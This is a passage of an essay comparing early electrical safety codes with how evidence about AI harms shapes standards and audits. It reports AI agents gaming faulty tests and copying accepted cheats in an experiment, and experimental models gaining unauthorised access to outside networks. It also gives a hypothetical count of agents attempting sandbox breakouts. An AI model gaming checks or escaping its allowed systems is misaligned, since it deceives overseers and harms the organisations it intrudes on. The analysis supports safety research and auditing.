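Kennelly wanted to connect the middle of the transformer's household coil to the ground. If street current broke through to that coil, it would have an easy path to the ground. Enough current might flow to melt the fuse on the street side, and the household wires would stay much closer to the voltage of the floor. In normal use, neither wire of a 110-volt circuit would differ from the ground by more than 55 volts.

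Ayer objected that grounding put a constant strain on the transformer's insulation. In practice some point on a long overhead line was always leaking to the ground. If the household coil was grounded too, the insulation between the coils had to withstand much of the street voltage all the time, and lightning might break it down. He preferred a device he had used at home for five years. It connected the household wires to the ground through high-resistance coils and cut off the supply if the voltage of the wires rose above about 500 volts. Kennelly answered that any transformer too weak to survive grounding ought to be replaced, but he was willing to consider Ayer's device.

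Fire insurers had their own reason to dislike grounding. On a grounded circuit, a single bare spot touching a gas pipe could start a fire. They had evidence for this concern, because current escaping to metal was the most common cause of burn-outs in their statistics. Their 1897 code required the wiring in every building to "test free from grounds". It required neither Kennelly's connection nor Ayer's device, although the new British rules called for automatic protection against this kind of failure.

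Each side had described a real hazard, and a rule that reduced one could increase the other. Better fuses and metal conduit eased the conflict, because a wire that touched grounded conduit would draw a large current and quickly melt its fuse. In 1913 the code began requiring grounding for most household transformer circuits.

That same year the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, began writing a separate safety code for power stations, outdoor lines and the methods workers used to maintain them. It had published a full version by 1916. In the same decade, most states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers or their insurers pay when a worker died. This gave employers and insurers a new reason to prevent accidents, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the laws prompted the federal code.

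Neither grounding nor fuses could protect someone who touched a live household wire. A fuse on an ordinary lighting circuit in 1897 carried several amps, while about a twentieth of an amp of alternating current can stop the heart. In the 1960s engineers developed a practical household device that compares the current leaving a circuit with the current returning. It cuts the power within a fraction of a second if about five thousandths of an amp is missing, because some of that current may be flowing through a person. The code first called for these ground-fault devices around swimming pools and extended them to bathrooms in 1975. The committee of 1896 met decades before these devices existed, but it could have required protection for transformers, since Ayer offered to supply a device for testing.

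### Did the code reduce fires and deaths?

The national code probably contributed little to the improvement in the New England mills, which had followed their own insurers' rules since the early days of arc lighting. It could have had more effect on shops and houses, whose owners had no such insurer overseeing them.

Equipment also improved during these years, so a fall in fires after 1897 would not by itself show that the code worked. A better test would compare cities that adopted it in different years. If fires per thousand installations fell soon after each city adopted the code, rather than everywhere at once, better equipment alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The test might still underestimate the code's effect, because manufacturers who changed their products to meet Boston's rules could sell the same products in cities with no rules. Nobody at the 1896 conference proposed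 such a comparison, which would have required insurers to count installations as well as fires.

The code and the equipment were partly connected causes. Brophy recalled that manufacturers at first could not cover underground cables satisfactorily with lead, but learned to when customers demanded it. Kennelly expected manufacturers to improve fuses in the same way if the code specified exactly what a fuse had to do. Some owners had reason enough to buy safer equipment without a rule. After an interruption on one Boston power circuit burned out nearly every motor, the company came to see the value of circuit breakers.

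The Boston figures are weak evidence that manhole explosions became less common. Lott counted 18 gas explosions in manholes since his department began about six years earlier, and only one in 1900, when crews did more underground work than ever. But at an average of three a year, the chance of having no more than one in a given year would be about one in five even if nothing had improved, and one earlier year had none.

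Lott also wrote that fewer linemen and other workers had accidents with the wires in 1900 than in any year since the department began, and he gave much of the credit to his department's supervision. The claim is plausible, because the city was separating high- and low-voltage wires on its poles and replacing iron lamp-posts with wooden ones, which conduct current less easily to a man working on the lamp. But he was reporting on his own department to the mayor, and he did not say how many accidents there were or how many men worked on the lines.

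## What kinds of evidence exist for feared harms from AI

The evidence for feared harms from AI is as varied as the evidence about electricity was in 1890. It includes individual deaths, crash rates, and arguments about machines that nobody has built yet. The table gives an example of each main kind of evidence from early electrification and another from 2025 or 2026.

| Kind of evidence | Electrical example | AI example |
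|---|---|---|
| Court and incident records | Coroners' reports on deaths from New York's wires | State lawsuits over ChatGPT |
| Counts with exposure | 23 fires after 65 lighting installations | Injury crashes per mile in driverless cars |
| Controlled experiments | Kennelly's shocks to dogs | Cheating that spreads among AI agents |
| Demonstrated capability | A bulb setting fire to a paper lampshade in Merrill's laboratory | Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography |
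| Forecast and argument | Edison's prediction that buried wires would kill people indoors | Predictions that AI will replace AI researchers |

The order is not a ranking. A careful argument can be worth more than a count that someone has made badly.

### Lawsuits and incident reports

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, according to Xinhua's *8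 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That reply does not settle whether the harms happened, and the courts have not yet tested the allegations.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of harms. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so the complaints are closer to one accusation than to eight. The national list of electrical deaths that a London newspaper printed in 1890 had a similar weakness, because much of it probably came from one person, Harold Brown.

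Suits by private individuals are closer to separate observations. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports seven suits that two advocacy groups filed on 6 November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death. But the groups presumably chose strong cases, so we can't infer from them what usually happens to chatbot users.

A private lawsuit can produce better evidence of how a death was caused than most New York coroners had. Chatbot messages often survive with timestamps, so a court can read what the chatbot wrote to someone in the hours before their death. It is harder to establish whether the person would have died anyway. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot and died by suicide at that rate, there would be 14,000 suicides a year among users even if the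 chatbot had no effect on anyone. Lawyers could find many deaths that followed disturbing conversations whether the chatbot had caused a thousand extra deaths or prevented a thousand. To tell which, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or count harms before and after a change in its safeguards.

A verdict might not establish how often ChatGPT hurts a child either. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so a court could decide that OpenAI misled parents without estimating that rate.

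Incident records are more useful for showing that something can happen. For years, the fear that an AI system would break into other people's computers without being asked rested mainly on argument. A coalition of 15 states alleges in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several networks in July 2026, which ended in a days-long breach involving Hugging Face, another AI company. The states have an interest in making the incident sound bad, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the October suits cite OpenAI's own admissions about it. An admission against one's interest is good evidence, as it was when Brown blamed direct current for two of the deaths in New York.

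The incident shows that this fear was not mistaken, but to estimate how often such breaches happen, we would also need to know how many times companies had run such models without one.

### Crashes per mile

Unlike chatbots, driverless cars have exposure figures, in the form of miles driven. Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own comparison, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had.

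A percentage hides how many crashes it is based on. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes, which lets us work out the rest:

Crashes expected from human drivers: 841 ÷ 0.82 = about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles.

Crashes Waymo's cars had: 1,026 − 841 = about 185, or 0.7 per million miles.

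With 185 crashes, chance could change the total by only about 27 either way, far too little to explain the gap between 185 and 1,026. The 1,026 is less certain because it is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads, and Waymo has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, checked Waymo's comparison with human drivers on earlier data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. To make the counts comparable, the researchers removed duplicate reports and estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of the crashes that a driver would have reported, in about 50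 million driverless miles. That rate is 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo found.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent above the human rate, though Waymo had driven too little there for the difference to mean much.

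The fear that Waymo's cars would injure more people than human drivers do has turned out to be exaggerated, at least for the streets where they have mostly driven. There isn't enough data to judge other companies' cars, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive and only Waymo volunteered its mileage. Cruise's cars had 50 crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS data, but without their mileage we can't tell whether they were safer than human drivers or much worse.

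A good average can also hide a specific hazard. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, but the cars had kept entering closures.

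Waymo's crash figures are compatible with California's ban, which the state imposed before a car had hit a road worker. The company had offered freeway rides in California only since November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on slower streets. A car can have an excellent record there and still be unable to recognise a closed lane at freeway speed.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also warned that Waymo's software keeps changing. Some of the 270 million miles were therefore driven with older versions. If each update makes the car safer, the average understates how safe it is today, but an update could also introduce a fault that wouldn't appear in data from earlier miles.

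### Deepfakes and elections

Later evidence has also weakened the fear that deepfakes would decide elections, though it is less conclusive than Waymo's crash counts. A deepfake is an AI-made picture or recording of something a real person never said or did. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from the 2024 elections. Half had no deceptive purpose, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar versions of the rest cheaply without AI.

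Deepfake tools had improved by the American midterm elections of November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, as the law firm WilmerHale noted that month in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Deepfakes could have decided who controlled Congress only by changing the results of many races in the same direction, which seems very unlikely. But we can't tell from a national result whether a fake recording changed the outcome of one close local race, or how many voters believed it.

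The fear that deepfakes would decide national elections looks exaggerated so far, but it was never mistaken, because a convincing recording released the night before a close vote could change the outcome. To measure the effect of deepfakes, researchers would have to compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not. Counting the fakes is much easier, but a count is weak evidence of how they affected votes.

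### An experiment on cheating

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction. Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents in such teams learn to cheat from each other.

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem and tests for checking its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input.

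When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied one factor at a time, which Brown had failed to do in his experiments on dogs. In one experiment, every agent saw the same cheat marked as accepted, but some also saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying was 96 percent without that line and 68 percent with it. Since nothing else differed, the line almost certainly caused the drop in copying. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

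The best-known figure from the study is weaker evidence. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid planted one cheater in each network but did not choose who else would cheat, and some problems may tempt more agents than others. On one of the two problems, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheaters. If Vaid pooled the two problems, these agents would widen the gap between 44 and 2 percent, because they did not cheat and would have had few cheating neighbours.

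Behavior also differed between models. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model reported the faulty test all 84 times.

The experiments show that seeing an accepted cheat can make some models cheat. They can't show how often this happens in real companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task involved a faulty test. Kennelly's experiments on dogs also couldn't show how often harm occurred in practice. But an experiment can reveal a hazard that ordinary testing misses. A company that tested Vaid's main model only on its own would have seen it cheat 7 percent of the time and might have thought the problem minor.

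### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages private and lets a computer check who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

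This is evidence of a hazard, but no one is known to have been harmed. It shows that the flaws exist and that AI can help people find them. To cause damage, an attacker would also have to find the flaws, turn them into an attack that the attacker has the resources to carry out, and use it on a system that still relies on the old mathematics. The announcement gives outsiders little basis for judging how hard these further steps are.

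Some demonstrations are easier for outsiders to examine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company published in July, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why the attacks on HAWK and AES differ as evidence. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack gives a subtler gain in speed, so a reader needs a mathematical proof of it. A computer can check the proof, but an expert may still need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

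Only a small group can run the December attacks. Publishing them would help criminals, so the public has to rely on people who have seen the details. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*). The companies are also acting on the discovery. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

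### Two forecasts

Some fears concern AI systems that do not exist yet. We can't count their harms or experiment on them, so people argue from trends and present systems.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Its authors all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

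On the same day Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

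The disagreement is partly about whether AI research or adoption sets the pace of change. If research accelerates greatly, as the forecasters expect, institutions may have little time to prepare. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, customers, regulators and managers will slow the adoption of even a very capable system, leaving more time to strengthen society's defences.

Events will test both views, though slowly. At the start of 2028 we should know whether AI outperformed top experts at virtually all tasks, but that one result will be weak evidence of who forecasts well. If it happens, the result will favor a person who gave it 65 percent over one who gave it 35 percent by a factor of only 1.9 (65 ÷ 35). A long series of scored forecasts would be much stronger evidence. The claim about the chasm by Kapoor and his colleagues is easier to track, because researchers can measure from year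 to year whether AI is catching up on open-ended work.

Neither forecast is directly about harm. Concluding that a very capable AI would cause a disaster also requires reasoning about who would control it, what it would do and which defences would fail. That reasoning can start soundly and still go wrong, as Edison's did about buried wires.

### What a clean record can rule out

People often answer forecasts of disaster by pointing out that no such disaster has happened. That is evidence against the forecasts, and we can calculate how strong it is.

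Suppose each use of a system carries the same small chance, *p*, of a disaster, and that what happens in one use doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. We want the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = 3.0 and *p* = 3/*n*.

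The statistical rule of three says that if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one event in those trials would have been more than 95 percent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

Road deaths show how slowly the bound falls. NBC Bay Area reported that Americans travel more than 3 trillion miles a year by road, at a time when Waymo had driven just over 25 million driverless miles. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or 1.3 for every 100 million miles. Suppose a company's cars had driven 25 million miles without a death:

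Upper bound: 3 ÷ 25 million = 12 deaths per 100 million miles.

That is about nine times the rate for human drivers, so the perfect record would not show that the cars were safer. The company would need about 230 million miles without a death to show that.

Cars can drive millions of miles in a month, but some feared harms from AI depend on much rarer events, such as the release of a new and more powerful model. If companies had released 100 powerful models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 percent on the risk per release. At that upper bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 releases would be 95 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), so the safe record would not rule out a very high risk.

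Bringing the bound down to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 safe releases. For a harm that might kill a million people, even that risk would mean an average of 100 deaths per release. The mill insurers could learn from frequent fires that caused small losses, but that method doesn't work for disasters too large to repeat.

Even these weak bounds assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, but AI models change quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace, task length grows eightfold in a year, so last year's safety record comes from agents that could not have attempted much of what this year's agents do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate assessment of an AI system may become misleading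 "within days or weeks" as the system changes. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero with every new model unless someone can show that it is at least as safe as the old one.

The trials also have to be independent. A billion conversations with one model provide much less evidence than a billion independent trials, because every copy of the model has the same flaws. If the model fails only in a situation that has not come up yet, another billion ordinary conversations will not reveal the failure.

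Finally, the rule covers only harms people would notice. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses in cryptography have always existed. A spy who found one years ago would have had every reason to keep it secret, so the public record would show no harm.

### Harms that anyone could invent

This reasoning seems to prevent us from dismissing any fear, however implausible. Anyone can imagine many disasters that have never happened, and after 1,000 safe uses of a system, the rule of three gives each disaster the same upper bound of 0.3 percent per use. A regulator who took precautions against all of them would have no money or time left for hazards that are hurting people now. Companies would also have good reason to invent disasters that only their competitors' products could cause.

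Applying the rule to all the disasters together answers part of this complaint. None of the thousand disasters happened in those 1,000 uses, so the bound on their combined risk is also 0.3 percent, provided that people would have noticed one. Inventing more disasters divides the same remaining risk among more names without raising the total.

A 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe per use is still far too high to accept, and we can't use the rule to decide which of the thousand disasters deserves attention. For that we need evidence about how each would happen, and much of it is available before anyone is hurt.

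Someone who raises a fear can start by listing the steps that would lead to harm, so that others can check them. The Sicilian villager's theory that telegraph wires caused drought fails at the first step, because the wires carried no water. The first steps in the fear that AI will help criminals break encryption have held up, and the open questions about the later steps are specific enough to investigate. A fear that nobody can divide into steps may still be correct, but it gives engineers nothing to test or fix.

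It also helps to say beforehand what result would count against the fear. Vaid recorded a range of predicted results before each experiment, so the results could have counted against the theory being tested. If the people who hold a fear would be equally worried by any result, experiments can't test it.

Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 10,000 times in a sealed test network. In 20 of those runs the agent tries to break out, and the safeguards stop it 19 times:

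Chance of an attempt: 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 percent.

Chance that an attempt succeeds: 1 ÷ 20 = 5 percent.

Chance of a breakout per run: 0.2 percent × 5 percent = 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000.

The single breakout is enough to calculate the overall rate of one in 10,000 runs, but the 20 attempts also show where the risk comes from. They would be informative even if the safeguards had stopped all of them. The laboratory would then know that its agents often try to escape and that only the safeguards prevent it, while someone who recorded only successful breakouts would see none in 10,000 runs. The estimate that 5 percent of attempts succeed is very uncertain because it depends on one success, but the laboratory could improve it by studying more attempts.

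Such calculations require companies to report close calls and the number of runs, as well as damage. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting system for AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation, and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Companies may be reluctant to volunteer embarrassing failures, so outside auditors would sometimes need access to their records.

Tests can understate or overstate a danger. An agent that behaves well alone may cheat in a team, as Vaid found, and a laboratory test may provoke behaviour that would almost never arise in ordinary use. If a fair test does not find the feared harm, the fear should lose support, but only for the models and conditions tested. If nobody has tested a fear, testing it will usually be more sensible than banning the product or dismissing the fear.

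It is sometimes reasonable to act before anyone has confirmed every step that could lead to a harm. Nobody has shown publicly that criminals can exploit the weaknesses in cryptography, but a thief can copy encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. Replacement standards already exist, and an organisation that waits for the first proven theft before switching to them will be too late to protect the messages already copied.

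## How AI standards bodies and auditors choose which risks to cover

Evidence about a feared harm from AI leads to a rule only if the people who write the rules accept it. In New York in 1881, fire insurers wrote the electrical rules, and they would have to pay for fires caused by any hazard they overlooked. Several organisations now write rules for AI, and most would lose no money by overlooking a hazard. They also disagree about how much evidence a risk needs before it belongs in a standard.

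### Who writes the rules

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by ISO and the IEC, two standards organisations in Geneva. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, duties, records and reviews through which a company controls its AI. Countries vote on the text through their national standards organisations. A draft passes if two-thirds of the voting members of the responsible committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Companies cannot vote, but their employees can help draft the text as members of national delegations.

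Under ISO/IEC 42001, each company identifies its own risks, then compares its safeguards with 38 listed in an annex. It can leave out some of those 38 if it explains why. The standard has no list of hazards that every company must guard against, so nobody has to prove that a hazard exists to get it included.

The European Union's AI Act leaves less of this choice to the company. It names the harms that matter as those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details, which their joint committee, JTC 21, is now drafting. National standards organisations vote on the drafts, and larger countries' votes count for more. Once the Commission has officially listed a finished standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet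 the part of the Act that the standard covers.

JTC 21 therefore has more say over how companies control a risk than over which risks to cover. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses after considering factors set out in the Act. One factor is whether a use has already caused harm or serious concern, and "documented allegations" to national authorities can serve as evidence. An allegation is weak evidence, but the Commission must also consider how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

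For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, the EU has a separate code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it using comments from about a thousand participants, who did not vote on the final text. Companies that sign it promise to assess four risks from their most capable models: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. They must also look for other risks of similar scale. A risk could be included without proof that it had already hurt someone, and loss of control was included largely because of experiments and arguments about future systems.

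The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) succeeded the Bureau of Standards, which wrote an electrical safety code in the 1910s. NIST staff published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after public comment but without a vote. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks and deliberately leaves out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. This evidence rule is the strictest of the group. It would probably have excluded the fear that a model might break into other companies' networks without being asked, as an experimental OpenAI model did two years later.

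NIST's list also depends on who is in government. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This was a political choice about what the framework should cover, whatever the evidence on misinformation shows.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The firm takes advice from outside specialists but decides on the text itself. Its testing resembles that of Merrill's laboratory more closely than the others' does, because testers try to make the agent fail, for example by getting it to leak data or invent facts. The firm can add a new risk within months, which lets it react quickly to incidents. It can also add risks that suit its insurance business, and outsiders have no vote to stop it.

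### The White House accord

The newest commitments came from a meeting between company executives and President Trump. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company is to set up: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the people responsible for the other three.

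The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. Incidents probably prompted the last item. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord addressed this hazard within months, much as the New York insurers had responded to their first fires.

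The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives most of them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

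The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Under the accord, the companies whose models need checking also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices themselves. By contrast, the conference that drafted the National Electrical Code planned to let manufacturers speak at its future meetings but not vote on the rules. The AI companies know more about their models than anyone else. Edison had the same advantage with his lighting system, yet he told insurers that it could not cause a fire.

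Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that outside monitoring can work on those terms. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he responded to an earlier comparison between bank regulators and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, including Anthropic's. He argued that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

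The history of wiring partly supports him. New York's underwriters delayed many of Edison's first customers without relying on any statute, so the penalty does not have to come from a government. But the underwriters could refuse customers the fire insurance they needed. An auditor hired under the accord can report a failure to the board, but the company can still release the model.

The table compares what each set of rules checks and how often its writers plan to revisit it.

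| Rules | What an assessor looks at | Planned review |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures | At least every five years |
| JTC 21 standards | Procedures and features of high-risk products | At least every five years |
| EU code of practice | Procedures, including how a company tests its models | At least every two years |
| NIST framework | Nothing, unless a company chooses to assess itself | By 2028 |
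| AIUC-1 | Procedures, and the agent itself | Every three months |
| White House accord | A company's controls | No date set |

If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it will double 15 times in five years:

Growth between five-year reviews: 2¹⁵ = about 33,000-fold.

Growth between two-year reviews: 2⁶ = 64-fold.

Growth between quarterly reviews: 2^0.75 = about 1.7-fold.

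The trend may not last that long, and some rules would still be useful if it did. A duty to keep records of failures makes as much sense for a strong agent as for a weak one, but the tests an agent must pass will soon be too easy. Insurers made a similar distinction in 1899, when they promised to revise their list of approved electrical fittings every three months but changed the code itself less often.

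### Two requirements and two wiring rules

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a process for assessing the risks of its AI, apply it consistently and keep records. An auditor checks whether the process exists and whether staff follow it. The company fails if, for example, it has released a system without the assessment its own process requires.

Suppose two companies use the same customer-service agent, which gives wrong advice about refunds in 2 percent of conversations. One company has set its own limit at 1 percent and has to fix the agent, while the other has set its limit at 5 percent and can leave the agent as it is. Both can hold a certificate. New York's 1881 rule required every owner's wires to have 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps needed, so a wire with only 20 percent to spare failed.

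The difference is reasonable because every wire overheats in the same way, while a 2 percent error rate might be fine for film recommendations and terrible for drug doses. No single limit would suit all the systems that ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Checking a company's procedures can also reveal faults that testing a sample would miss, as Merrill's factory inspectors found. But a customer can tell from the certificate only that the company set a limit and kept to it, not whether the limit was any good.

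The accord's call for models that "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" is closer to a product rule. The national electrical code of 1897 had a comparable rule against current going where it shouldn't. The wiring in a building had to "test free from grounds." An inspector could check this by connecting a meter between the wires and the earth, and the wiring failed the test if too much current leaked.

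An auditor can't yet apply the accord's rule in this way, because "unexpected" has no fixed meaning. An agent that opens a website its user never mentioned may be doing its job. The company would first have to list the systems an agent may use for each task. The auditor could then run the agent many times and count how often it used a system not on the list.

Someone must also decide how many failures are too many. Suppose the agent stays within its limits in 3,000 varied test runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If customers run the agent a million times a day, it could cause up to 1,000 intrusions a day. The auditor would need 3 million clean runs to lower that upper bound to one a day. The result would still apply only to the tools the agent had during the test, since an agent with a new tool can reach new systems. The minimum standards due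 in January could supply both the list and the acceptable failure rate.

### What an auditor would need to see

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies that allow deeper access usually do so under private contracts and can influence what the assessors examine and publish. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed to replace this arrangement with something closer to a financial audit. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. One works at UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory.

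They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. As Mascellino describes it, the accord's list of controls does not cover social effects. An auditor could therefore find that all of OpenAI's controls under the accord work without examining the harms to children over which eight states are suing the company.

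To check a company's claims, auditors would need to see inside the models and learn how the company trained them. They would also need governance records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. Each source can expose a different problem with the claims. Auditors might find an undisclosed large training run in the computing figures, or learn from an engineer that a safety review took place after the decision it was meant to inform.

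Companies have good reason to guard this information, since a thief who copied a model could use it without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share.

The proposal has four assurance levels, which show how much an auditor had to take on trust. The lowest describes the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the authors recommend the lowest as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Without a stated level, a board member who reads that a model passed an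 outside audit can't tell whether the auditor inspected the model or a description of it. The deadlines the White House published for the accord cover hiring auditors but not what the auditors will be allowed to see.

Anthropic has gone further in one respect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company, which he runs, has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access much like an employee's. Their closest equivalent in the electrical record is the inspector who regularly visited a switch factory, sometimes without warning. That inspector could withhold labels from a bad batch, but access alone does not give an evaluator comparable power.

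An auditor who only verifies a company's claims can also miss a hazard the company never thought of. Merrill's laboratory missed the danger of asbestos dust this way. Brundage and colleagues would partly address this problem by letting auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit as problems emerge. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee may hesitate to widen an audit, so Brundage and colleagues also want other ways of paying auditors, limits on staff moving between AI companies and audit firms, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

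### Lessons from older technologies

People who write about AI policy have drawn several lessons from early electrification. Few of them are historians, and the more careful ones warn that their history may contain mistakes. The warning matters because popular accounts often claim that alternating and direct current were equally dangerous, which is false for household shocks.

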